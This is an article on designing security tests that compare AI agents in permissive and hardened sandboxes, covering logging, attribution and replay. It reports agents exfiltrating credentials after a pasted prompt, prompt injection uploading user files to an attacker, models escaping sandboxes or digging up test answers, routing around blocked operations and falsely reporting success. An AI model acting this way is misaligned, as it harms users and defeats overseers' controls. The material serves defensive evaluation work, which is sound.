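# Comparing AI agents in permissive and hardened sandboxes: how to design a meaningful security test

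## What a side-by-side sandbox test compares

A sandbox is an environment that limits what a program can read, change, run and contact. Software engineers have long used sandboxes for programs they do not trust, and companies and research institutes now use them for AI agents, which write and run code that nobody has reviewed. To find out what a sandbox achieves, a tester can run the same agent on the same task under two conditions, or arms, and compare what happens. The permissive arm is the baseline and has few or no restrictions. The hardened arm enforces the rules under test.

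If an agent leaks a password in the permissive sandbox but not in the hardened one, the hardened sandbox may have blocked the leak, or the agent may never have tried to leak anything there. If it never tried, the sandbox blocked nothing, and the same agent may leak the password on another day. Much of the difficulty in designing such a test is telling these two cases apart.

### Agent, harness, policy and control

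A language model on its own produces text. It becomes an agent when a program called the harness gives it tools such as a command line, a browser or an API (an interface that programs use to call one another). The harness sends the model a task, reads the reply, carries out any tool call, returns the result to the model and repeats. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of agent design, describes a practical agent as a model operating inside a harness, since the harness determines what the model can reach and how it may act. A tester who changes the harness between arms of the test therefore changes the agent, even if the model stays the same.

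Without a sandbox, a coding agent's commands usually run with all the permissions of the person who started it. *Sandlock* (2026), a paper on confining agent code on Linux, lists possible consequences on a developer's machine: accidental deletion of a whole directory tree, access to an SSH key (a file used to log in to other machines), a connection to an attacker's server, or a build script that downloads a program and immediately runs it.

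The policy is the stated set of rules on which operations the agent may perform. An operation is one concrete act, such as writing a file or opening a connection. A security control is a mechanism that enforces part of the policy. Controls may not match the policy exactly, since the policy may forbid reading a key that no control protects, and a control may also block operations that the policy doesn't forbid.

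### What a sandbox restricts

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents under progressively tighter policies. It groups restrictions by surface (network, files and privileges) and relates each surface to control families in NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls. The restrictions use ordinary Linux mechanisms. All network traffic passes through a proxy, which forwards requests only to destinations on an allowlist. The file system is read-only outside a small workspace. The agent runs as an ordinary user and cannot become root, the administrator account.

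Credentials need separate treatment because the damage from a stolen key occurs outside the sandbox, on whatever system the key opens. The simplest control is to keep the key out of the sandbox. Anthropic's engineering account, *Scaling Managed Agents*, describes two ways to do this. For code repositories, the access token goes into the Git configuration during set-up, so the agent can fetch and upload code without handling the token. For other services, the tokens sit in a vault outside the sandbox, and a proxy fetches them and makes the call for the agent.

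Which of these restrictions matter most? NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, written from the experience of the company's AI Red Team, treats three as mandatory:

- blocking network access except to known-good destinations
- blocking writes outside the workspace
- blocking writes to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are

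The last two are there because some files run as programs later. A line added to a shell's start-up file runs the next time somebody opens a terminal, and a configuration file inside the workspace may define a hook, a command that the harness runs automatically and often outside the sandbox. NVIDIA recommends, but does not require, blocking reads outside the workspace and keeping secrets away from the agent. That ranking is defensible while the network block holds, because an agent can do only limited harm with a key it can read but not send, but it leaves the network block as the key's only protection.

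A tester could write all of these restrictions into the prompt instead, but that would only make the model less likely to break them, whereas the operating system can enforce them on any process. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that looked like routine set-up work. The prompt included instructions to read the file holding the employee's cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user, a filter on the model had nothing anomalous to catch, and Anthropic concludes that only network controls and file boundaries hold in such a situation. The 25 runs amount to a permissive arm with no hardened arm for comparison, so the conclusion about network controls is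 an inference from how they work. The inference is good if the controls are set up correctly.

Checks inside the harness fall between a prompt and an operating-system control. The harness can inspect each command before running it, or ask a person to approve it. Human approval quickly becomes less effective. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted roughly 93% of permission requests. NVIDIA explains that with automatic inspection, once a permitted command starts another program, the harness can't monitor or stop what that program does. Attackers exploit this by using an approved tool to reach a forbidden one. Operating-system controls cover every process in the sandbox, however it started.

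### A running example

For example, a coding agent might be asked to fix a bug in a software repository under a policy with three rules. The agent may write only in the workspace, the folder that holds the repository. It may contact only a package mirror, a server with copies of the libraries the project needs. It may not read a planted credential, a fake key that the testers have put where a real one might be.

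| Rule | Control in the hardened arm | An operation that breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| No writes outside the workspace | Read-only mount of everything else | Adding a line to the shell's start-up file |
| Network access only to the package mirror | Proxy with one destination on its allowlist | Sending a file to an outside server |
| No reading of the planted credential | Denial of reads at that path | Printing the key file to the screen |

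The permissive arm uses the same agent, repository, bug and planted key, but none of the three controls is active. Both arms run inside identical outer containment, a boundary around the whole experiment that keeps test actions away from real systems.

The policy is close to ones that developers already use. On macOS, *Aegis OS* (2026), a design for running several coding agents on one machine, generates a profile that denies writes outside the workspace, denies reads of sensitive credential paths, and limits outbound connections to a local proxy. The credential rule needs its own control. By default, Claude Code's sandbox confines writes to the working directory but permits reads across almost the entire computer, according to Anthropic's documentation. A tester who relied on that default would have a hardened arm with no control enforcing the credential rule. Planted keys are also an established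 test device. Four of the 15 containment challenges in *SandboxBench*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), require the agent to find planted credentials.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, runs its tests at one of two levels described in *Isolation Levels*, which could serve as the two sides of a comparison. At "standard", the sandbox is usually an ordinary container (a packaged environment that shares the core of the host's operating system), and each task sets its own network access. At "strict", the container runs without privileges, on a runtime that separates it from the host's core, and can connect only to what the evaluator lists. METR's example list contains only the two hosts that serve Python packages. Because the levels differ in several ways at once, comparing them can show the combined effect of the restrictions but not the effect of each one.

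### Where the boundary lies

"The agent runs in a sandbox" can describe different arrangements. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes the one used in Inspect, the open-source framework AISI maintains for testing models. The model and Inspect itself stay outside the sandbox, and Inspect sends the model's commands into it, so wrecking the sandbox does not wreck the program that runs the test.

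It is easy to misjudge what runs inside the sandbox. According to AISI's *Sandboxing*, a page of Inspect's documentation, a tool's own code runs in the evaluation process, and only the work it requests through a particular interface runs in the container. A web-search tool, or a custom tool that makes its own connections, can therefore still reach the internet when the container's network is turned off. Inspect's automatically generated container configuration has no network access, but a configuration that the tester supplies replaces it entirely, and the container software then allows outbound connections by default. A tester who writes a custom file to limit memory in the hardened arm can therefore open the network without noticing.

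Inspect also supports the opposite design, in which a complete agent such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI runs inside the sandbox and a relay passes its model calls out. This puts far more of the agent's activity under the sandbox's controls, but not all of it. AISI's *Agent Bridge* notes that some tools, such as web search, run on the model provider's servers, so an agent that requests one reaches the network regardless of the sandbox's rules. Inspect withholds these tools unless the evaluator grants them, and METR advises its users to treat enabling one as granting network access.

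Commercial developers have their own reasons for moving the harness out of the sandbox. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* describes a harness inside the sandbox as convenient for prototypes, but OpenAI prefers to keep authentication, audit logs and human review in trusted infrastructure. Anthropic first ran all of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, inside a virtual machine. It then moved the agent loop out because any failure at start-up made the product unusable, but code that the agent executes still runs in the virtual machine.

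Many products fall between the two designs. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands but not its other tools, its hooks or its connections to external tool servers. Anthropic advises users who want to confine these too to run the entire process in a sandbox. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes a similar split in an agent called IronClaw, which confines tools it calls directly but not those it reaches through an external tool server.

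In a comparison, an operation outside the sandbox boundary is equally unrestricted in both arms. If the bug-fixing agent edits files through an unconfined tool, the hardened arm will show writes outside the workspace even though the read-only mount works. If the log covers only the sandbox, those writes will not appear in it.

### Three questions in one comparison

A tester can compare enforcement, attempts and outcomes across the two arms of the bug-fixing test. Enforcement is whether the controls block the operations the policy forbids and allow the rest. Attempts are the operations the agent tries, whether or not they take effect. Outcomes are the resulting harm and useful work, such as a leaked key or a repaired bug.

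Outcomes alone don't show whether a control was enforced, though testers often treat them as if they do. Suppose the agent works on the bug 20 times in each arm, and reads the planted credential in eight permissive runs and no hardened ones. The agent may have tried to open the file in eight hardened runs, and the control denied it every time. Or it may never have tried in the hardened arm, where the rule contains a misspelt path and protects nothing. Only a record of attempts and denials can distinguish these cases, and if there were no attempts, the control remains untested.

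Attempts will probably change between arms. Davidovich and colleagues observed that after a denied action some agents retry, some find another route and some give up. An agent that cannot install a library might abandon the task before it has any reason to look for a key, while one that keeps retrying will make more forbidden attempts without doing more harm. An agent may also realise that it is being tested. *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an AISI experiment in which an agent told to explore its surroundings worked out that it was inside one of the institute's evaluation sandboxes. AISI warns that an agent with this knowledge may behave differently, and that a very bare environment can itself reveal the test. Hardening tends to make an environment barer, so it may change the behaviour that the tester is trying to hold constant.

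Harm can also occur when a sandbox enforces its policy perfectly. Claude Cowork's allowlist had to include Anthropic's own API for the product to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's account. Anthropic concluded that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," because the proxy had enforced a flawed policy. A package mirror that accepts uploads would create the same vulnerability in the running example.

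Useful work belongs among the outcomes for a simple reason. A sandbox that blocks everything leaks no keys and fixes no bugs.

### Stating the threat

What counts as a good result depends on what the sandbox is meant to withstand, which varies among the organisations that build sandboxes. When AISI released its toolkit, its primary concern was agents damaging infrastructure by accident, although it was also running more tests of deliberate escape. NVIDIA's guidance is chiefly about indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a repository or a tool's reply. Anthropic distinguishes harm that a user asks for, harm from outside attackers and harm that nobody asked for. The last category includes cases of Claude models escaping a sandbox to complete a task, and of others searching a repository's history for the answers to a coding test.

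The same control can be adequate against one of these and weak against another. Running the agent as an ordinary user will stop it from overwriting system files by mistake, but AISI tells users of Inspect not to rely on this against an adversarial model, because a capable one may obtain root in its container.

In the running example, a mistaken agent might delete a directory outside the workspace while cleaning up after a failed build. A hijacked agent might find a comment in the repository with instructions to read the credential and send it to an outside server. An agent pursuing a forbidden shortcut might try to download the corrected code from the project's public site instead of finding the bug. Each needs a different test. Many runs on ordinary bugs may be enough to reveal mistakes, but they reveal little about hijacking unless someone plants the hostile comment, and little about shortcuts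 unless a corrected version exists for the agent to look for.

A threat statement fixes these choices before the first run. For the hijacking case, it could specify that the attacker wants the contents of the planted credential and can add text to the repository, but cannot alter the harness, proxy or package mirror. The sandbox would fail if those contents reached any destination outside it, including one on the allowlist.

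## Recording which operations succeed and which are blocked

Once the threat statement has defined what counts as a security failure, the testers need to record the operations that could lead to one. The record needs more labels than "success" and "failure", because a failed operation is evidence that a control works only if the control blocked it. For example, if the agent sends a file to an outside server and the file doesn't arrive, the proxy may have refused the connection, but the server may also have been down or the agent may have mistyped the address.

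Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, used a real sandbox on a Windows machine to run 94 commands that the policy should have stopped, and five took effect. If the only labels were success and failure, the other 89 would count as failures, and the sandbox would appear to have stopped about 95% of the commands. But of those 89, the tools or the shell refused 57, the approval step refused four, the agent itself declined five, ten could not run in that installation, 11 ran without effect, and two were inconclusive. Only the 61 commands refused by the tools, shell or approval step and the five that took effect tested the sandbox, so five of 66 (7.6%) took effect. Of those five, three deleted files inside the workspace, one was contaminated by scratch files the agent had made for itself, and one was a real escape.

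### Six outcomes

| Outcome | What it implies about the control | What it implies about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Never attempted | Nothing | It had no occasion for the operation, or declined it |
| Allowed and took effect | It lets the operation through, which is a gap if the policy forbids it | It tried, and had the means |
| Allowed but failed for an unrelated reason | It would probably let the operation through next time | It tried, and met a missing file or a dead server |
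| Denied by the control | It works against this operation by this route | It tried |
| Denied, then same end reached by another route | It works against one route, and another is open | It adapted |
| Unknown | Nothing | At most that it tried |

When an operation fails for a reason unrelated to the sandbox's controls, the record should show where it failed. A proxy that forwards a request to a dead server has allowed the request, but if the agent misspells the name of the program that sends the request, nothing reaches the proxy and the control remains untested. Jing left five commands out of the main attack figures because PowerShell, the Windows command shell, rejects them as unknown under any policy, so their failure shouldn't be attributed to the policy.

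The boundary between "never attempted" and "denied" depends on what counts as an attempt. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) distinguishes the call an agent proposes from the call that runs, because the two differ when there is a gate between them. A proposed command that the harness refuses is both an attempt and a denial, but it doesn't test the operating-system control behind the harness. Singh and Srinivasa (2026) had this problem with their own records in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*. Their harness refused some file writes and web requests before passing them to the container, so a request recorded as refused under the label "sandbox" may never have reached the sandbox. The log should therefore record which layer refused each request.

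Recording an operation as blocked also requires evidence that a control blocked it. Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, counts an attack as prevented only if its effect is absent and a control's action, such as a refusal or a pending approval request, explains the absence. A timeout doesn't meet this definition because the effect is absent but no control action explains why.

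When a blocked agent gets the same result another way, the record should include whether the policy permitted the alternative. The policy has worked as intended if an agent that cannot download a library from the public index gets it from the package mirror. But an agent that cannot send a file to an outside server and uploads it to the mirror instead has still caused the harm the block was meant to prevent.

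Testers can easily miss some of the ways an agent could change a file. Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, tried six ways of changing an agent's memory file against five Linux controls. Marking the file read-only stopped the agent's account from overwriting, extending or emptying it, but the account could still delete or replace the file, because those operations depend on the folder's permissions. Three stronger controls blocked all six operations, but also blocked an update the operator had approved. No model chose the steps, so the experiment shows which operations were possible, not how often agents attempt them.

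"Unknown" is the right label when part of the record is missing. Singh and Srinivasa's scoring program returns no verdict if the run failed or if the list of files or received requests is missing. In one of their studies, 12 of 80 runs had no verdict. Of the 12 attack runs that had only a guard (a program that inspects the agent's tool calls) as a defence, four did harm and four had no verdict, so the true number of harmful runs is between four and eight.

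*WeClawArena* (2026), a test environment for agents that work for several users, excludes runs with missing records from its denominators and reports them separately. That is fair if records go missing equally often in every arm. But in Singh and Srinivasa's study, all 12 missing verdicts came from arms with the guard, because the guard's own judging model had failed to return a readable answer. Reporting the range of possible results avoids the problem. Davidovich and colleagues note that a truncated log can still show that a denial happened, though not that none did.

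### Operations to list before the run

Before the run, testers should list three kinds of operations: those the sandbox must deny, those that must still work, and borderline ones, with the intended treatment of each. Jing's benchmark stores the policy's expected verdict and the observed verdict in separate fields, so a disagreement between them stays visible and nobody can explain it away later.

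A sandbox that blocks everything would get a perfect score on a test made only of forbidden operations. In Singh and Srinivasa's most restrictive arm, which had no network, none of the 36 attack runs caused harm, but only 12 of the 24 ordinary runs were completed because every run that needed the network failed. Liu pairs 18 attacks with 25 legitimate workflows so that a sandbox cannot score well by refusing everything.

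The list of forbidden operations should have separate entries for adding, overwriting, renaming and deleting files, because a rule such as "no writes outside the workspace" covers several operations. In Jing's model of the Windows sandbox, any location where writes were blocked was also protected from deletion. But when Jing ran the commands in the actual sandbox, a file outside the workspace, on another disk volume, was deleted.

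Each forbidden operation must also be able to take effect in the permissive arm. One of Singh and Srinivasa's attacks, a simple write to a protected file, never succeeded even without restrictions, so its zero successes in the hardened arms were not evidence that the restrictions blocked it.

The test should include the operations the agent needs, in the form the agent uses. Singh and Srinivasa wrote a rule that let the agent publish a status message only if the text matched one of four exact strings. A scripted check with a correct string passed, but the rule blocked the agent's own harmless messages because they contained a backslash and the letter n where it expected a line break. A later version of the rule ignored such differences and accepted both harmless messages while still rejecting both attacks.

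The temporary folder is a borderline case because it lies outside the workspace, but many build tools write to it. Jing traced wrongful denials of ordinary work to a mismatch in which the policy allowed writes to the workspace and the temporary area, but the sandbox allowed them only in the session's working directory. If the testers don't decide beforehand whether to allow these writes, they can later call the same denial a success or a nuisance, whichever suits the result. Uploading to the package mirror is also borderline because the mirror is an allowed destination, but under the threat statement a leak to any destination counts as a failure.

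No list of operations will be complete. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), a paper on programs that judge whether an agent has done its task, notes that unrequested side effects often cannot be anticipated and recommends a separate pass over the record to find them. In a sandbox test, that means reviewing every changed file and received request, adding a line to the list for anything unexpected, and marking it as a late addition.

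### Ranking the evidence

*AI Sandboxes* (2026) includes evidence capture, along with isolation, in its definition of a sandbox. Five sources of evidence are usually available. The most reliable way to tell whether an operation took effect is an independent check of the final state, followed by the enforcing mechanism's log, the operating system's error codes, the command's exit status and, last, the agent's transcript. The enforcement log is the best source for why an operation failed, because an unchanged file looks the same whether a control denied the write, the disk was full or nobody tried.

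Singh and Srinivasa's check of the final state is a good model. Before each run, they start fresh test servers, put a new random token in the secret file and take a snapshot of the workspace. Afterwards, they measure harm by comparing the files with the snapshot and looking for the token in the requests the servers received, without using the controls' own logs.

This method misses files that the agent changed and then restored, traffic that went somewhere other than the test servers, and secrets in a form that the search doesn't cover. In one set of 72 runs, the original search found five encoded disclosures, and a later one found three more. The method also misses reads, because opening a key file doesn't change it. To check the credential rule, the testers also need a log of reads.

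The check must be outside the agent's reach. *The Missing Boundary* (2026), a study of how agents exceed their authority, includes modifying evaluation records in its classification of failures. An agent could also delete a log by accident while tidying a folder. The danger is greater in the permissive arm, where the agent can write to the log unless the testers keep it elsewhere. The test servers, snapshots and logs therefore belong in the outer containment, under an account the agent cannot use.

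An enforcement log is the best proof that an operation was blocked, provided each entry can be matched to a particular attempt. Liu gives every request its own identifier so that an earlier denial isn't mistaken for the cause of a later failure. Logs can still be incomplete, and missing entries make it look as if the agent attempted fewer operations. Jing's audit log lost 9.66% of its entries when two programs wrote to it at once and 31.32% when eight did, until Jing added a lock that let only one write at a time. Chen and colleagues accept a run only after checking that their recorders were working. They also performed 16 known operations beforehand to confirm that the recorders could detect each type of change.

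If testers count attempts from proxy logs, the permissive arm will appear to have none, because it has no proxy. Both arms need the same independent recorder, such as one that captures programs' requests to the operating system. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agents in real environments, records process, file and network events together with the agent's messages.

An error code narrows down the cause of a failure but may not identify it. On Linux, writing to a read-only mount returns a distinctive code, EROFS, but the general "permission denied" code, EACCES, also appears on any computer when a user tries to open someone else's private file. A "403 Forbidden" response to a web request may come from the proxy or from an ordinary website that requires a login. If the same error occurs in the permissive arm, the control under test did not cause it.

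The exit status is a number that a command returns when it ends, normally zero for success. A script can return zero even if a control denied one of its steps, and some programs return a nonzero number when nothing is wrong. The deletion that escaped Jing's sandbox returned zero with no sign of a denial, and only checking the disk revealed that a file was missing from a place the sandbox should have protected.

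The same ambiguity arises while a harness is running. OpenAI's Codex CLI developers wrote in a code comment (preserved in a third-party copy of the change *bug: sandbox denied error logs*) that they had no "fully deterministic way" to tell a sandbox denial from another failure. Their program looks for known exit codes and for certain keywords in the output. A tester who relies on the harness's "denied" label is therefore relying on a guess.

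The transcript is the best source for what the agent proposed, but a poor one for what happened. When Singh and Srinivasa's exact-match rule blocked four messages, the agent claimed each time that it had published the message, but the test server had received nothing. Judging a run from its transcript can go wrong even when the agent is honest. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) reports that some harm leaves no evidence in the transcript. In its experiments, changing only the framing of the task changed the verdicts of a judge that read transcripts, but not those of a judge that inspected the final state. Whether the agent reports a denial truthfully is still worth recording as a separate result. *The Missing Boundary* counts a run as safe if it ends with a correct report of a block.

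### Operations, runs and tasks

Testers can count results per operation, per run or per task. Counting by operation measures how well the controls match the policy. Counting by run measures how often something harmful happens during a run, and counting by task shows whether the result holds beyond a single repository.

Retries distort counts of operations. A package installer that cannot reach a server usually tries again without input from the model, so one blocked download can produce a dozen denials. The sandbox then appears to block more and the agent appears more aggressive, though neither has changed. Davidovich and colleagues include retries in their totals and acknowledge that this inflates the totals. To measure the control, testers can instead record an operation and its retries by the same route on one line, with the number of retries in a separate column as information about the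 agent. An attempt by a different route is a new operation and gets its own line.

Repeated runs of one task have a similar problem, because they tend to fail in the same way. One of Singh and Srinivasa's defences let harm through in two of 36 attack runs, but both were repeats of the same task, so they show only one weakness. Chen and colleagues had 60 ordinary runs from 20 scenarios, and treated the runs as 20 groups when calculating the uncertainty of their results.

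Repeats are still necessary. In a separate experiment, Jing asked three models to judge the same cases five times each, at the setting meant to minimise randomness. All five answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model.

### A worked log

Suppose the bug-fixing agent runs once in each arm, on a repository with a hostile comment that tells it to read the planted credential and send a project file to an outside server. The package mirror, the public package index and the outside server are test servers in the outer containment, and each records what it receives. The testers have listed ten operations and decided on the two borderline ones, lines 4 and 5.

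| Line | Operation | Intended | Permissive arm | Hardened arm | Evidence in the hardened arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edit the faulty source file | Allow | Took effect | Took effect | File differs from snapshot |
| 2 | Download a library from the mirror | Allow | Took effect | Took effect | Mirror's log; library present |
| 3 | Download test data from the mirror | Allow | Failed: file missing | Failed: file missing | Proxy forwarded the request; mirror had no such file |
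| 4 | Write to the temporary folder | Allow | Took effect | Denied | Read-only error; no new file |
| 5 | Upload a project file to the mirror | Deny | Never attempted | Took effect | File present on the mirror |
| 6 | Add a line to the shell's start-up file | Deny | Took effect | Denied | Read-only error; file unchanged |
| 7 | Delete a folder outside the workspace | Deny | Took effect | Never attempted | No deletion in a complete log of attempted changes |
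| 8 | Download a second library from the public index | Deny | Took effect | Denied, then permitted route | Proxy's denial; same library fetched from the mirror |
| 9 | Send the project file to the outside server | Deny | Took effect | Denied, then unpermitted route | Proxy's denial; upload in line 5 |
| 10 | Read the planted credential | Deny | Took effect | Unknown | Transcript shows a script that opens the file; log of reads has a gap |

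The controls should deny the six operations in lines 5 to 10. In the hardened arm, they denied three and one succeeded. The agent never attempted line 7, and the result of line 10 is unknown. The controls therefore denied three of the four attempts with a known result, or 75%. With line 10 included, the rate is between three and four out of five, or 60% to 80%. A tester who used only the labels "succeeded" and "blocked" would count lines 7 and 10 as blocked and report five of six, or 83%.

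Retries could make the figure look much better. If the package installer tried the public index 12 times before the agent turned to the mirror, counting each try would give 14 denials in 15 attempts with a known result, or 93%.

The four operations on lines 1 to 4 should all work. The controls wrongly denied one of them, a false-denial rate of 25%. Of the four, three took effect in the permissive arm and two in the hardened arm. The missing test data does not explain that difference, because the download failed in both arms.

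In the permissive arm, the agent attempted five of the six forbidden operations, and all five took effect. In the hardened arm, those five had no known effect, but only three of those results (lines 6, 8 and 9) can be attributed to the controls. When results are counted by run, the hardened sandbox did no better than the permissive one, because the project file left the sandbox in both arms, once through the outside server and once through the mirror.

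One run per arm is far too few to estimate how often any of this would happen, but it is enough to find faults in the set-up. The mirror accepts uploads the testers meant to forbid, and the read-only mount covers a folder they meant to leave writable. They can correct both and repeat line 10 with a working log of reads. Line 7 is harder to resolve, because the agent may not try to delete the folder in the next run either.

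## Separating changes in the agent from changes in the controls

In the worked log, the agent deleted a folder in the permissive arm and never tried to in the hardened one. Over many runs, differences like this can account for most of a fall in harm. To see how much, testers need two numbers. Let *a* be the share of runs in which the agent attempts a forbidden operation, and *s* the share of those runs in which such an operation takes effect. The share of runs that end in harm, *h*, is their product:

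*h* = *a* × *s*

A control acts directly on *s*. The model, the prompt, the task and the agent's reaction to earlier denials all act on *a*.

### How much of the fall is due to the controls?

Suppose the bug-fixing agent runs 100 times in each arm, with these results:

| | Permissive arm | Hardened arm |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a forbidden attempt | 40 | 10 |
| Runs in which it took effect | 36 | 5 |
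| *a* | 40% | 10% |
| *s* | 90% | 50% |
| *h* | 36% | 5% |

The 31-percentage-point fall in harm overstates how well the hardened sandbox's controls work, because they let half of the attempts through. If a less cautious model attempted forbidden operations in 40% of runs and the controls still stopped only half, harm would rise to 20%.

How much of the 31-point fall is attributed to the controls depends on which change is counted first. If the controls change first, with attempts still at 40%, lowering *s* from 90% to 50% cuts harm from 36% to 20%. The controls then account for 16 points and the change in the agent for the other 15. If the agent changes first, with *s* still at 90%, lowering attempts from 40% to 10% cuts harm from 36% to 9%. The change in the agent then accounts for 27 points and the controls for only 4.

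The estimated benefit of the controls is 16 points if the agent behaves as it did in the permissive arm, and 4 points once the agent has become cautious. The estimates differ by 12 points because either the change in the agent or the change in the controls would have prevented that much of the harm on its own. Splitting this overlap evenly would give the controls 10 points, but that figure describes neither situation. The larger estimate is usually more relevant to a security test because the testers can't count on the next agent being cautious.

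Both estimates assume that the two arms contain the same kinds of attempts, which is often untrue. Suppose every forbidden attempt was an upload of a project file, and each run used one route. In the permissive arm, the agent tried the outside server in 36 runs, mistyping the address in four of them, and the package mirror in four other runs. In the hardened arm, it tried each route five times. The proxy blocks every upload to the outside server and none to the mirror, so *s* is 50%. If the same controls had faced the permissive arm's 40 attempts, only the four uploads to the mirror would have taken effect, and the different mix of attempts alone would have lowered *s* to 10%.

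The value of *s* in the hardened sandbox also comes from only ten attempts. Five succeeded, so the 95% confidence interval for *s* runs from about 19% to 81%.

### Replaying the same operations in both arms

Replay removes the difference in attempts. The testers record the operations from one run and carry them out again in another arm, with no model choosing the steps:

1. Run the agent in the permissive arm and record each operation, its arguments and the state of the files beforehand.
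2. Restore the starting state and replay the recording in the permissive arm. Repair or set aside any operation that no longer behaves as it did, such as a command naming a temporary file whose random name has changed.
3. Restore the starting state again and replay the recording in the hardened arm.
4. Compare the outcomes operation by operation.

In the upload example, 36 of the permissive arm's 40 attempts took effect. If the testers replayed all 40 in the hardened sandbox, four would take effect, a fall of 32 points. They can also replay the ten hardened attempts in the permissive sandbox. If all ten took effect there, compared with five originally, the controls would account for 5 points. The earlier estimates of 16 and 4 points came from multiplying averages, whereas these come from running the same attempts in both sandboxes.

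A blocked operation can cause later ones to fail. If a script writes a file outside the workspace and then uploads it, blocking the write leaves nothing to upload, and the replay never tests the network control. Restoring the recorded state before each forbidden operation avoids this but requires more set-up.

*When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (2026) describes a small replay of this type. A program made a fixed series of tool calls without a model, while the researchers varied only the time at which they scored a delayed write and whether runs shared a service's state. They repeated each condition ten times, but noted that the repetitions verify the constructed schedule and don't sample a population of tasks. Similarly, replaying one upload 100 times in a sandbox shows whether the proxy treats it consistently, but doesn't measure how often agents attempt uploads.

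Some replay tools are unsuitable because they don't carry out the operations. *AgentReplay* (2026) compares the speed of systems that serve language models, and imitates the delay of each tool call instead of making the call again. This avoids repeating side effects, but leaves no operation for a security control to block. *NovaFabric* (2026) had the opposite problem. Its replay engine supplied stored model responses but sent tool calls to the live environment, so a replayed process tried to open a real network connection to the recorded host. A sandbox test must carry out real operations, so the replay should run inside the same outer containment as the original runs.

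An alternative that takes fewer resources is to check the recorded operations against the policy without carrying them out. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) reports that teams can use AWS Greenlight, Amazon's service for checking agents' tool calls against approved rules, to see which recorded calls a proposed rule change would block. This shows which operations the rules allow, but it won't reveal a read-only mount that covers the wrong folder, because the check never accesses the mount.

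In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) used this method to establish a baseline. Their guard checks each tool call against formal rules before the call reaches the tool. They ran five Qwen models on simulated customer-service tasks, then applied the rules to the records of the unguarded runs. They found at least 33 forbidden calls that had executed and changed something. In the two guarded arms, the guard stopped 1,702 calls.

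The 33 includes only calls that took effect, while the 1,702 includes 551 invalid calls, such as calls to tools the agent didn't have. The 1,702 also includes repeated attempts after a denial, which an unguarded agent can't make because nothing has denied it. The difference between the counts therefore isn't evidence that the guard prevented 1,702 harmful acts or that the agents had become far more aggressive.

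Replay cannot show what an agent would do after a denial. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar limit in scheduling agents' work, where past records reflect the old policy's choices and a new policy would change what happens next. Davidovich and colleagues replayed the reference solutions of 89 coding tasks under their strictest policy. Only 50 still worked unchanged, but the researchers found permitted solutions to another 32 tasks. A failed replay therefore shows that the policy blocks one solution, but an agent may find another.

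### Recording denials without enforcing them

In log-only mode, the agent still chooses its own steps. The control evaluates each operation and records any it would have denied, but lets them all proceed. SELinux, an access-control system built into Linux, calls this permissive mode. The name is confusing here because a permissive arm need not evaluate any policy. Red Hat's *Fixing Problems* explains that administrators can apply permissive mode to a single process domain (a group of processes under the same rules) while SELinux still enforces its policy on the rest of the machine.

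Other systems have equivalents. AppArmor, another Linux access-control system, has a complain mode, although it still enforces explicit deny rules. A website's Content Security Policy limits where its pages may load scripts and other material from, and with the report-only version, the browser reports violations without blocking them. An ordinary read-only mount has no such mode, so testers would need SELinux or a recorder that compares each write with the policy to test the running example's write rule this way.

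SELinux can log a denial for an operation that it allowed. In an example from Red Hat's *Denials for Permissive Domains*, SELinux logged a denial for a web server's request, but the accompanying system-call record contains "success=yes". A tester who searched only for denials would count this operation as blocked, even though it took effect.

Log-only mode has a clear advantage over a permissive arm with no controls, because the same instrument counts attempts in the log-only and hardened arms. It also gives a limited prediction of the hardened run. If the agent sees the same files, messages and tool results in both arms until a control denies something, its behaviour up to that point can differ only by chance. The share of log-only runs with at least one would-be denial therefore estimates the share of hardened runs with at least one real denial. The log also gives an estimate of how often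 each operation will be the first one denied.

The prediction fails after the first denial. In the log-only arm, the agent downloads a library from the public package index and finishes the repair. In the hardened arm, the download fails, and the agent may use the mirror, give up, or search the machine for a credential for another server. The log-only run does not show that search, and it can record denials that would never occur under enforcement. For example, if an agent reads the planted credential and then sends it out, the log records two would-be denials, but a hardened sandbox that blocked the read would leave the agent with nothing to send.

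Administrators had this problem with ordinary programs long before AI agents. In *Switching to enforcing mode introduces new policy issues?*, a mailing-list discussion, someone writing their first SELinux policy had removed every denial in permissive mode, then found new problems under enforcement. A respondent explained that permissive mode reports a given denial only once until a cache of past decisions is reset. Permissive mode can also produce extra denials. In a bug report, triger_t quoted a passage from the Fedora Linux guide because something in it seemed mistaken. The passage describes a program that stops when SELinux denies it access to a directory, but in permissive mode continues and generates a denial for each file inside. The number of denials logged in permissive mode can therefore be too low or too high, even for a program that makes no decisions.

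The arms are also hard to make indistinguishable, because an agent can list the mounted file systems, check which user it is running as, or find the proxy's address in its settings. The log-only arm should have the same user account, proxy and visible settings as the hardened arm, and differ only in that its controls log prohibited actions without blocking them.

### Announcing restrictions and enforcing them

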